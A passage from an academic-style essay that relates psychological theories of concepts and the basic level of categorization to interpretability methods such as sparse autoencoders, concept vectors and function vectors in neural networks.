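Most interpretability researchers don't fit models to human behaviour, as Kruschke did with ALCOVE. If ALCOVE had made more errors on Type II than on Type IV, that would have been evidence against his choice of exemplar units, because people don't make more errors on Type II. Kim and colleagues instead compare a concept activation vector with vectors from random pictures, which tests whether the network is sensitive to the concept but not whether it learns the concept the way people do. This suits their purpose of explaining the network. Comparisons with people, such as those by Battleday and colleagues and by Shani and colleagues, usually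 involve a network that has finished training, so they can't show whether, during training, it had difficulty with the same categories as people or made the same temporary mistakes.

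## Levels of generality: animal, dog or beagle

Rogers and McClelland's semantic network learned to separate animals from plants before it learned to separate birds from fish. Children learn words in a different order, usually "dog" before "animal" or "beagle". Adults who see a picture of a beagle also tend to call it a dog. Psychologists call this preferred level of generality the basic level. Broader categories, such as "animal", are superordinate, and narrower ones, such as "beagle", are subordinate.

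### How psychologists found the basic level

In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) compared what the members of a category have in common at each level of generality. People listed few attributes that all furniture shares, many that chairs share, and hardly any more for kitchen chairs. The results were similar when people described the movements they make when using an object. Everyone sits on a chair in much the same way, but no one movement goes with furniture in general.

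The researchers also laid outlines of objects over each other. The outlines of two chairs overlapped far more than those of two pieces of furniture, and narrowing the category to kitchen chairs increased the overlap by less. When people heard a name and had to decide whether a picture matched it, they were fastest with basic names. They also used basic names when they named pictures unprompted.

For living things, the basic level was "tree" and "fish", which is broader than the "maple" and "trout" the researchers had expected. One explanation is that the participants, who were students, knew little about trees and fish.

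Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested that idea with experts on dogs and on birds. In their own field, the experts used subordinate names as often as basic ones and categorized equally fast at both levels. Subordinate categories were also as distinct from each other as basic ones. So the basic level lost its advantage, but the subordinate level didn't clearly replace it.

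Tversky and Hemenway proposed in *Objects, Parts, and Categories* (1984) that parts explain the preference for the middle level, such as "dog". Chairs share a seat and a back, which give them a similar shape and determine how people use them. Kitchen chairs and armchairs have mostly the same parts and differ in other ways.

### Category utility

Rosch and colleagues suggested that basic categories, such as dog, have the highest cue validity, which for dogs and barking is the share of barking things that are dogs. But Gregory Murphy pointed out in 1982 that cue validity can't be higher for a middle-level category than for a more general one that includes it. Every dog is an animal, so the share of barking things that are animals is at least as high as the share that are dogs.

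Asking how well a category predicts properties has the opposite problem, because narrower categories predict them at least as well on average. Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, combined this prediction with how common the category is. The category utility of *C* is

*P*(*C*) × [Σₖ *P*(*f*ₖ | *C*)² − Σₖ *P*(*f*ₖ)²],

where the sums run over every possible value *f*ₖ of every attribute. The squares come from a simple model of guessing. If a person guesses a value as often as it occurs, with probability *P*, the guess is right with probability *P* as well, which gives *P*². The bracket is therefore the number of extra attributes that a person guesses correctly after learning the category.

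Here is an invented world of eight equally common things.

| Thing | Alive | Shape | Sound | What people do with it | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | yes | dog | barks | walk it | white-tipped tail |
| Poodle | yes | dog | barks | walk it | curly coat |
| Siamese | yes | cat | meows | stroke it | dark face |
| Tabby | yes | cat | meows | stroke it | striped coat |
| Claw hammer | no | hammer | bangs | swing it | split head |
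| Mallet | no | hammer | bangs | swing it | wooden head |
| Hacksaw | no | saw | rasps | push and pull it | thin blade |
| Handsaw | no | saw | rasps | push and pull it | wide blade |

Without knowing the category, a person guesses "alive" correctly half the time, each of the next three attributes a quarter of the time, and the detail an eighth of the time, which is 1.375 correct guesses out of five on average.

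| Category | How common | Correct guesses | Gain | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1/2 | 2.75 | 1.375 | 0.69 |
| Dog | 1/4 | 4.5 | 3.125 | 0.78 |
| Beagle | 1/8 | 5 | 3.625 | 0.45 |

"Dog" wins because it predicts nearly as much as "beagle" and applies twice as often.

The result depends on what a person knows and what they encounter. Learning more details that differ between all eight things raises the utility of "beagle", but it overtakes "dog" only when there are more than 22 such details. Changing how often each thing is encountered has a quicker effect. At a dog show with equal numbers of beagles and poodles, "dog" has a utility of zero, because everything there is a dog, while "beagle" has a utility of 0.25.

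Which level comes out best also depends on how the gain is measured. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) builds on the idea of category utility and proposes that people learn the categories that have the most mutual information with the features of their experiences. In the table, the bits that each level gives about the five attributes add up to 5 for animals and tools, 9 for the four middle categories and 10 for the eight narrow ones. The narrowest level has the highest total, so a theory based on total information needs some other limit on the number of categories. Dividing each total by the number of categories gives 2.5, 2.25 and 1.25, which puts the "animal" level slightly ahead.

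The invented table can therefore show how a middle level might score highest, but not that it usually does. Corter and Gluck (1992) provide better evidence in *Explaining Basic Categories*. They report that category utility predicted the basic level in data on natural categories and in data from learning experiments with artificial ones.

### What models call things

In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) asked whether models that take both images and text also prefer basic names. They showed two open models 28,250 photographs from 565 everyday categories, such as "anchor" and "antelope", and asked them to describe the main subject "in minimal words". They counted a response as basic-level if it contained the category's name. In a second test, the models had to name the relevant kind of expert, claim to be one, and then describe the subject.

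| Prompt | Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | Molmo 7B-D |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 52% |
| Expert | 54% | 49% |

Both models exceed 50% with the ordinary prompt, so Sawyer and colleagues conclude that both prefer the basic level. The researchers chose that threshold themselves, and their test doesn't show whether a response without the category's name is broader, narrower, a synonym or wrong.

They interpret the lower rates under the expert prompt as the shift that Tanaka and Taylor found. The drop is too large to be chance, although the paper's counts imply test statistics of about 14 and 7, not the 77 and 17 it reports. But responses were limited to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and under the expert prompt the introduction used some of these, so some descriptions may have been cut short. The drop is also small compared with the human effect, and the scoring can't show whether the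 models moved to narrower names.

Even if a model strongly preferred the word "dog", we would learn little from that about what happens inside it. Models learn from text and captions by people who mostly write "dog", so they could produce the word whether or not their activations distinguish beagles from poodles. People, too, can call an animal a dog while knowing its breed.

To test whether models know the narrower categories, researchers have to ask for them. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) had 365 Italian speakers list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, pasta and hammers. They kept only the answers that at least 10% of people gave, which left 1 kind for some things, such as sunflowers, and as many as 31 for pasta and for dogs. Eight language models, two of which also accept images, then did the same task.

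Only 53% to 82% of the models' answers, depending on the model, occurred in a large collection of Italian web text. Many of the rest extended a familiar pattern, such as a candelabrum with thirteen arms. Among valid answers, only 24% of the best model's top five matched people's. For dogs, people's top five were the labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. The best model's top five had the beagle and Siberian husky instead of the dachshund and chihuahua, which doesn't seem to be a failure to understand dogs. One model gave 26 real kinds of orchid, whereas people gave 5.

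Pedrotti and colleagues then gave the models lists of up to ten kinds and tested which category name made the most probable sentence. The models chose the right basic category out of 187 in 84% to 98% of cases, but the right superordinate category out of 12 in only 38% to 64%. The advantage of the basic level is large, since guessing is easier with 12 options than with 187. Part of it arises because some names contain the category word, as the Italian for "Christmas tree", *abete di Natale*, contains the word for "fir". Like the naming study, this test shows which words the models predict together.

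### Which levels a network represents

In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, an image model that learned without labels. They compared the autoencoders' features with the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, which belong to a hierarchy of broader categories.

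For each feature, one study found the narrowest group that included every class the feature responded to, then calculated the fraction of that group's classes it covered. At layer 24, one feature responded to 7 bird species, or 12% of the bird classes. By layer 36, there were 90 features that responded to more than one class and covered their groups completely. These groups included sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, and warships.

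So a network can have features at several levels without anyone naming the levels. But these 90 features were fewer than 1% of the autoencoder's 12,288, and a feature can easily match a small group. For example, ImageNet's only whales are the grey whale and the killer whale, so a "whale" feature needs to respond to just two classes. Olson and colleagues didn't test whether one level was clearer than the rest.

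### A corgi as a dog plus something else

In 2024, Kiho Park and colleagues proposed a geometry for such hierarchies in language models. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it as giving each category two representations. For dogs, one is a vector for being a dog, and the other is a small subspace in which the breeds are the corners of a shape. The vector for "corgi" is the sum of the vector for "dog" and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

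Suppose a model with a three-dimensional space represents "dog" as (3, 0, 0) and each breed as "dog" plus an extra vector, which is (0, 1, 0) for corgis and (0, 0, 1) for greyhounds. Then "corgi" is (3, 1, 0) and "greyhound" is (3, 0, 1), so both breeds have the same position along the "dog" direction. If real models followed this pattern exactly, every breed would be equally typical of dogs along that direction.

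The same example shows that the level of a concept activation vector depends on the analyst's negative examples as well as the positive ones. Suppose the positive examples are corgis and the negative ones are random things that average (0, 0, 0). The difference of means is (3, 1, 0), on which a corgi scores 10 and a greyhound 9, so the vector mostly detects dogs even though every positive picture shows a corgi. If the negative examples are greyhounds instead, the difference is (0, 1, −1), and the part that represents dogs disappears.

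### Feature splitting and absorption

A sparse autoencoder is trained without example sets for particular concepts, so how general its features are depends on other choices, especially the size of its dictionary. A small dictionary may have a single feature for dogs, while a larger one has separate features for corgis, greyhounds and other breeds. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, found evidence of this narrowing in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They scored each feature by how similar the images that activate it are to one another, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly. In the last layer, the highest score was 0.57 when the dictionary had as many features as the layer had dimensions, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. But the average score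 rose only from 0.12 to 0.19 and then fell back to 0.13, so a larger dictionary doesn't make all its features narrower.

Absorption is a different problem, in which a narrow feature takes over some of a broad feature's cases. A "dog" feature might respond to every breed except corgis, because a separate "corgi" feature responds to those instead. The training objective encourages this. Autoencoders try to rebuild activations accurately while keeping few features active, or keeping the sum of their strengths low. There are two ways to rebuild the corgi at (3, 1, 0) with features of length 1:

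- A "dog" feature with strength 3 and a "corgi among dogs" feature with strength 1. Two features are active, and their strengths add up to 4.
- A single "corgi" feature pointing along (3, 1, 0), with a strength of about 3.16.

Both are exact, but the second is sparser. Anyone who relied on the "dog" feature to find dogs would then miss the corgis.

People's categories can also fail to nest. James Hampton showed in 1982 that people may agree that car seats are chairs and that chairs are furniture, yet deny that car seats are furniture. The cause is different, because a car seat resembles a chair but lacks much of what is typical of furniture, whereas a corgi that the "dog" feature misses can be a typical dog.

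### Autoencoders with built-in levels

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, are one attempt to prevent absorption. They are trained to reconstruct the activations from the first group of features alone, from the first two groups together, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Because the first group must reconstruct activations without using a "corgi" feature from a later group, training encourages a "dog" feature in the first group to respond to corgis too.

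Pach and colleagues used photographs of many species to check whether the groups of features matched biological levels. They chose group sizes to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each feature, they took the images that activated it most and calculated how deep in the taxonomy the species' common ancestors were. The average depths for the five groups were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06. Later groups were somewhat more specific, but the three features meant to match kingdoms were much narrower than a kingdom.

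Muchane and colleagues built Park's geometry into the autoencoder. Each broad feature has its own small autoencoder, which runs only when the broad feature is active and adds at most one narrower feature. This corresponds to adding "corgi among dogs" to "dog". Their design rebuilt activations from the language model Gemma 2-2B more accurately than a standard autoencoder did, and it had less absorption in a test about the first letters of words.

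Some of its hierarchies aren't hierarchies of kinds, though. A feature for marriage has narrower features for engagement and divorce, and one for the Bay Area has a narrower feature for Stanford. A divorce is not a kind of marriage, and Stanford is a place within the Bay Area. These groupings by topic or location are sensible, but the psychology of levels concerns cases where every member of the narrower category also belongs to the broader one.

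Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, 2026) compared six kinds of autoencoder on activations from image models. For the five without explicit levels, they built a hierarchy afterwards from how often one feature was active when another was. They then checked, among other things, whether features lower in the hierarchy were more specific, whether features under the same parent were similar, and whether a parent was active whenever one of its children was.

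With CLIP, a standard autoencoder had features that formed sensible groups, but most of the hierarchies had only about two levels. The exception was a Matryoshka version that nests the number of active features instead of the size of the dictionary. Its deepest branches reached 5.67 levels on average over three training runs, though only about a third of its features lay at the third level or below. Muchane and colleagues' design made parent and child features active together, as intended, but the child features were usually no more specific than their parents. Grandien and colleagues conclude that its hierarchy "lacks semantic meaning" on these data. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result of Muchane and colleagues, who used a language model and judged the hierarchies mainly from examples.

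They also found partial absorption. Among inputs that activated both the broad and narrow features, the broad one tended to be weaker when the narrow one was stronger. A threshold on the broad feature might still classify the input correctly, but the feature's strength would be a poor measure of how well the broad concept applies.

The scores come from image similarity, not from people's judgements, so the hierarchies can contain odd groupings. One hierarchy placed angels among the birds, probably because of their wings. Another put swimming pools and billiard tables together under "pool", which makes sense only because CLIP learned from text as well as images.

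### Does any theory or method prefer a level?

The classical theory gives no reason to prefer "dog", since "animal" and "beagle" could have equally good definitions. Prototype theory doesn't either, because a prototype can summarize a category at any level. Exemplar models usually use a formula that divides similarity among rival categories. It can give the probability that something is a dog instead of a cat, but it isn't designed to choose between "dog" and "animal" when both apply. The theory-theory can explain why experts prefer different levels from other people, but not which level people with a given amount of knowledge will prefer.

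Category utility predicts a basic level, but it measures how useful a category is, not how people represent it. A person could store a highly useful category as a definition, a prototype or a set of examples. Rosch and Mervis similarly suggested that natural categories tend to be as easy to tell apart as possible. This is a claim about which categories people form, and prototype theory needs such a claim in addition to its account of what people store.

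With methods that start from example sets or attribute lists, the analyst chooses the level of generality. Training a sparse autoencoder comes closer to selecting a level. A feature's contribution to reconstruction accuracy is roughly how often it is active multiplied by how much it reduces the error when it is, which has the same form as category utility. A common, informative feature should therefore appear even in a small dictionary. But a larger dictionary has room for rarer features, and the pressure for sparsity can then favour "corgi" over "dog" for some inputs. The level therefore depends on settings that researchers choose, whereas people's basic level depends on their knowledge and surroundings.

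A network might still have a basic level that no autoencoder setting reveals. Researchers could calculate category utility from the network's activations by measuring how much knowing that something is an "animal", a "dog" or a "beagle" improves prediction of them. They could then check whether the best level matches the one people use. Olson and colleagues had the hierarchy and activations for this test, but they measured how completely features covered groups, not which level predicted the activations best.

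## Whether one definition of concept can serve every method

Each psychological theory of concepts explains some experiments that the others don't. The philosopher Edouard Machery thinks that this is because the word "concept" covers several different things, and that psychologists should probably stop using it. Researchers in explainable AI use the same word for a similar variety of formats.

### Machery's case for dropping the word

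In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, Machery (2009) explains that psychologists usually take a concept of dogs to be a body of information about dogs that a person stores in long-term memory and uses by default when sorting, reasoning or understanding sentences. Information used by default comes to mind without special prompting. For example, people who read that a cheetah can outrun a man don't think of a day-old cheetah, although they know that a man could outrun one. Machery calls information that is not used by default background knowledge.

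His argument has six steps:

1. For most categories, a person has a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory, and uses all three by default.
2. These are separate concepts, not parts of one concept.
3. They have little in common that interests psychologists. They contain different information, people use them in different mental processes, and people probably acquire them in different ways.
4. Concepts are therefore not a natural kind, which is a class whose members share many scientifically important properties because of some common cause. Samples of water are a natural kind because they all consist of H₂O.
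5. Scientists should drop a term that doesn't refer to a natural kind, unless the benefits of keeping it clearly outweigh the costs.
6. Keeping "concept" encourages psychologists to look for a general theory that doesn't exist, so they should speak of prototypes, exemplars and theories instead.

The evidence that people have all three comes from experiments that favour different theories. When people judge whether a property of one category extends to another, they often rely on similarity and typicality, but tree experts tend to reason about causes.

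To decide whether two bodies of information belong to one concept, Machery asks whether retrieving one makes the other easier to retrieve and, when the two lead to conflicting judgements, whether one judgement overrides the other. Someone who expects grandmothers to have grey hair can still accept that a young-looking woman with a grandchild is a grandmother. Having a grandchild overrides looking young, so both beliefs can belong to a single concept. But some people seem to accept conflicting judgements about tomatoes. When Machery and Seppälä asked people about pairs of sentences such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit", between 20% and 80% of participants, depending on the pair, agreed with both. Machery suggests that they used a theory of tomatoes for one sentence and a prototype for the other. However, "in a sense" also encourages people to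 look for a reading that makes each sentence true, so the result is weak evidence for two concepts.

### Replies that keep the word

Weiskopf (2008), in *The plurality of concepts*, agrees that people have several kinds of concept for the same category, but denies that this makes the word "concept" useless. He defines concepts by what they do. They represent categories, people use them to sort things and draw inferences, and they combine into larger thoughts. Prototypes, exemplars and theories can all do this. They could form a broad kind with narrower kinds inside it, just as animals include octopuses, roundworms and humans.

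Machery answers part of this. Prototypes, exemplars and theories are all bodies of knowledge in long-term memory, but psychologists use that property to pick out concepts, so finding it in all three isn't a discovery. Weiskopf therefore looks for generalisations that don't follow from the definition. One is that people who think Sophie is a black cat can infer that she is a cat, whichever kind of concept they use for cats. This generalisation seems rather uninformative, since people can also infer that a black blicket is a blicket without knowing what a blicket is.

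His example of combining concepts is stronger. People may know that wooden spoons are large because they remember particular spoons, and they may decide that a Harvard graduate who became a carpenter isn't materialistic because of a theory about people. A process that draws on both exemplars and theories needs a description that covers both. Machery himself reports that people seem to combine concepts by a single process that uses prototypes, exemplars and theories, although he thinks the processes are separate in sorting and inference.

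In hybrid theories, the prototype, the exemplars and the theory are all parts of a single concept of tomatoes. *Concepts as Pluralistic Hybrids* tries to combine this idea with pluralism. The tomato sentences count against hybrids if people really treat the conflicting judgements as equally good. Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, replies that people who think about the conflict usually resolve it by deciding that tomatoes are fruit that shops put with the vegetables. Thinking about gold and water would not lead them to merge those two ideas. Löhr also rejects the requirement that a concept consist of information used by default, because many psychologists now think that the information people use changes with the context.

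His proposal is that information belongs to one concept if memory connects it in the right way. It is hard to say which way is right, since people also connect tomatoes with ketchup, which is a separate concept. The obvious answer, that the prototype and the theory are both about tomatoes, makes belonging to one concept depend more on what the information is about than on how memory organises it.

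On one view, a single mental representation gives a person access to many kinds of information. Edwards (2010), in *Unity amidst heterogeneity in theories of concepts*, suggests that a unified theory of concepts may still be possible if we separate what makes a concept the concept it is from the mental structures and processes that involve it. This is close to the distinction between a concept and a conception. A person could have one concept of dogs and a very mixed conception of them, and Machery's evidence would then be about conceptions.

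Unlike some other commentators, Harnad (2010) supported Machery's proposal to drop the word “concept”. In *Eliminating the “concept” concept*, he suggested speaking instead of category detectors, some inborn and some learned, and of category names that people combine into definitions and descriptions.

Taylor and Vosgerau (2019), in *The Explanatory Role of Concepts*, argue that nobody can settle this dispute by asking which view explains the evidence best, because each side has a different idea of what needs explaining. The terms "prototype" and "exemplar" are enough to explain why people behave differently in two sorting experiments, but a word that covers them all is useful for explaining how such different representations belong to one system. Whether researchers who study neural networks need the word "concept" may also depend on what they want to explain.

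### What carries over to neural networks

Surveys and software in explainable AI define "concept" in several ways. Poeta and colleagues distinguish four types. A concept of stripes could be the label "striped" (symbolic), a cluster of similar patches that an algorithm found without labels (discovered), a patch from one photograph of a zebra (prototype), or the phrase "black and white stripes" (textual). Unlike these four, the *Interpreto* definition requires the network to use the concept. It also allows for concepts that no one has described yet. A looser definition, any high-level property that people can understand, includes all the stripe examples but excludes features that people cannot understand, even if the network relies on them.

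Machery's argument, applied to these methods, would be that their formats have little in common, so researchers should stop using the word "concept". But his evidence concerns several kinds of information within one mind, whereas explanation formats differ because researchers chose different ones. Fitting a vector and a region to the same activations produces two objects, but that doesn't show that the network has two kinds of concept.

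Some of the formats, such as concept regions and differences of means, are also closely related mathematically. An example set and an unlabelled sparse autoencoder feature have much less in common.

Weiskopf's defence doesn't transfer easily to neural networks either. His definition requires concepts to combine, but adding the directions for "pet" and "fish" did not produce a good account of pet fish. It also requires concepts to represent a category, but a successful probe shows only that activations contain information about the category. So by his standard, researchers haven't shown that most of the vectors and regions they call concepts are concepts.

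A version of Machery's argument could still work if it relied on evidence from inside a single network. Researchers would have to show that the parts of the network that do one of a concept's jobs are different from the parts that do another.

### One relation, two sets of components

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found something similar for concepts that are relations between words. A language model can infer a relation from a few examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it outputs "dirty".

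They tested seven relations: opposite, synonym, category, effect of a cause, translation, past tense and plural. For each relation, they wrote 50 prompts in each of three formats: a list of questions and answers in English, a similar list in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. They gave the 1,050 prompts to four open models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Qwen 2.5.

In each layer of such a model, components called attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. Opiełka and colleagues ranked the heads by two methods.

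- **Activation patching** looks for heads that cause the right answer. The researchers scrambled the examples, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", so that they no longer showed a relation. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much more probable "dirty" became. Adding up the outputs of the heads with the largest effects gives a function vector, an idea from earlier work.
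- **Representational similarity analysis** looks for heads whose outputs group the prompts by relation. For each head, the researchers calculated how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts. They correlated these similarities with a table that contained 1 for pairs with the same relation, whatever the format, and 0 for all other pairs. Adding up the outputs of the heads with the highest correlations gives what they call a concept vector. It is not the same thing as a concept activation vector.

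The two methods picked different heads. The table shows how many heads appeared on both lists.

| Model | Top 5 heads | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The separation is clear for the highest-ranked heads but not complete. The two lists of 100 heads share 28, while two random lists of 100 from Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads would share about 10. Both kinds of head also occur in similar layers.

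Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when they came from list prompts and from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors for the same relation were much more alike across formats, partly because the researchers had used the same prompts to choose attention heads with this property. A better test is to add each vector to the model's activations and observe the effect.

The researchers wrote ambiguous prompts with three examples of one relation, two examples of English-to-French translation, and a new word. With the relation "opposite" and the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the beginning of *salé*, the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". They then added an "opposite" vector taken from prompts in one of the three formats. The table shows the largest gains in probability, in percentage points.

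| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English list | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French list | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The French fragments are the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, and the answers to the multiple-choice questions came in brackets, so the function vectors encoded the format as well as the relation. Across the relations and models, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. The "salty" example may make both kinds of vector look more effective than they are, because the researchers had tuned the vectors' strength on prompts about opposites.

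In another test, the ambiguous prompts were in Spanish. Concept vectors from English prompts pushed the model towards the Spanish opposite, such as *muerto* for *vivo*, rather than an English word. This is good evidence that concept vectors stand for the relation itself. But they had almost no effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation. The function vector seems to be needed to start the task, while the concept vector can only strengthen it.

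The two lists might have differed only because the researchers patched between prompts with the same format. To test this, they took a head's output from prompts in one format and inserted it into prompts in another, in all six combinations, for Llama 3.1 70B. The top five heads always included some of the function-vector heads and never a concept-vector head. But in the two combinations that went from the list format to multiple choice, the largest effect was only 0.01 or 0.02, so those two results are weak evidence.

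Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations for the split but tested neither. The concept-vector heads may recognise the relation while the function-vector heads carry it out, or the concept-vector heads may be a backup that the model rarely needs. The researchers looked only for heads that separated all seven relations at once, so they could have missed heads specialised in one relation. A relation such as "opposite" also differs from a category such as "dog", so the same split may not occur for categories.

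Even so, Machery's argument needs this kind of evidence. "The concept of opposites" could mean whatever makes the model produce opposites or whatever stays the same when the wording changes, and these two definitions pick out mostly different sets of heads.

TCAV and TCAR gave conflicting results on whether American crows have yellow wings, even though both methods started with the same examples. The results differed because TCAV measured an effect on the network's output, while TCAR counted the members of a region.

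### What a benchmark would rank

The score a benchmark uses can determine which method ranks first. The gains for "salty" show this, although results for one word don't indicate which method is better overall.

- If the score is the gain for "sweet" with vectors from the English list, the function vector wins by 56 to 49.
- If it is the average gain for "sweet" over all three formats, the concept vector wins by 46 to about 20 at most. ("Sweet" isn't among the five largest gains for the other two function vectors.)
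- If it is the average over the English and French lists, and French words for "sweet" also count, the function vector wins by 57 to about 52.

Each score is reasonable for some purpose. Controlling a model in a fixed setting requires a large effect, while finding out whether the model represents opposites in general requires a stable effect.

Human labels cause a similar problem. A benchmark that scores methods by how well they match the bird attributes favours methods that learn from those labels. A sparse autoencoder feature for some unnamed texture would score badly, even if the network relied on that texture to identify birds. A benchmark based on causal effects would have the opposite bias. It would penalise a probe that accurately detects information the network doesn't use, even if the probe was only meant to show that the information was there.

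*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, proposes a common framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims. It also stresses that researchers need to think carefully about what follows from the presence of information in a network. Adding dimensions to a benchmark helps only if the benchmark compares methods that make the same claim. It makes sense to rank probes by accuracy and steering vectors by their effect on unfamiliar prompts, but an average of the two scores would not measure either property.

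### One definition, a qualified word, or no word

A shared definition would make papers easier to compare and give newcomers a starting point. A broad definition, such as "any high-level property that people can understand", would fit most current work, but few findings about one kind of concept in this sense would hold for the others. A strict definition could require that the network uses the concept and that the concept stays the same across formats. This is attractive because researchers would have to show that something is a concept before calling it one. But neither vector for "opposite" has clearly passed both tests, and much of the existing literature would turn out not to be about concepts.

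Researchers could instead keep the word and always say which format they mean and what counts as an instance, as in "a concept region, fitted with a radial kernel, that includes every input with a positive score". This takes a few more words but would have made the disagreement about crows easier to see. People tend to drop qualifiers, though, and these two are not always enough. Function vectors and concept vectors are both sums of head outputs computed from the same example prompts, and neither includes a rule for which inputs count as instances. They differ in the test a head had to pass to be included. Researchers therefore also need to say what they selected for, such as causing the answer, staying stable across formats, or matching human labels.

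Dropping the word "concept" would be easier in research on neural networks than in psychology, because "direction", "region" and "example set" are already in use and are more precise. Barez and colleagues treat features as the units of representation in their field and cover concept-based approaches separately. But "feature" is hardly an improvement, because it can mean a property that people list for a word, a number in a network's input, or a vector in an autoencoder's dictionary. The people who receive explanations also need a word for what an explanation is about, since a radiologist wants to know whether the network took bone spurs into account rather than whether it has a direction.

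"Property" would serve that purpose, and the distinction behind it is worth keeping whichever word people use. Edwards's suggestion works for human concepts because a person's prototype and theory of tomatoes can both be about tomatoes. A CAV, a region and an attribute score can likewise all be attempts to find stripes, but the analyst decided that they were about stripes, and the network may have learned something else.

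One definition can therefore cover what analysts are looking for, as long as they have something in mind, but it can't cover what the methods find. It doesn't apply to a sparse autoencoder feature, for example, until someone has labelled it. For the methods' findings, qualifying the word "concept" seems the best of the three policies, provided the qualifier includes what the researchers selected for. This is less demanding than a strict definition, and a reader who knows that one "opposite" vector was chosen for its effect and another for its stability won't expect them to match.
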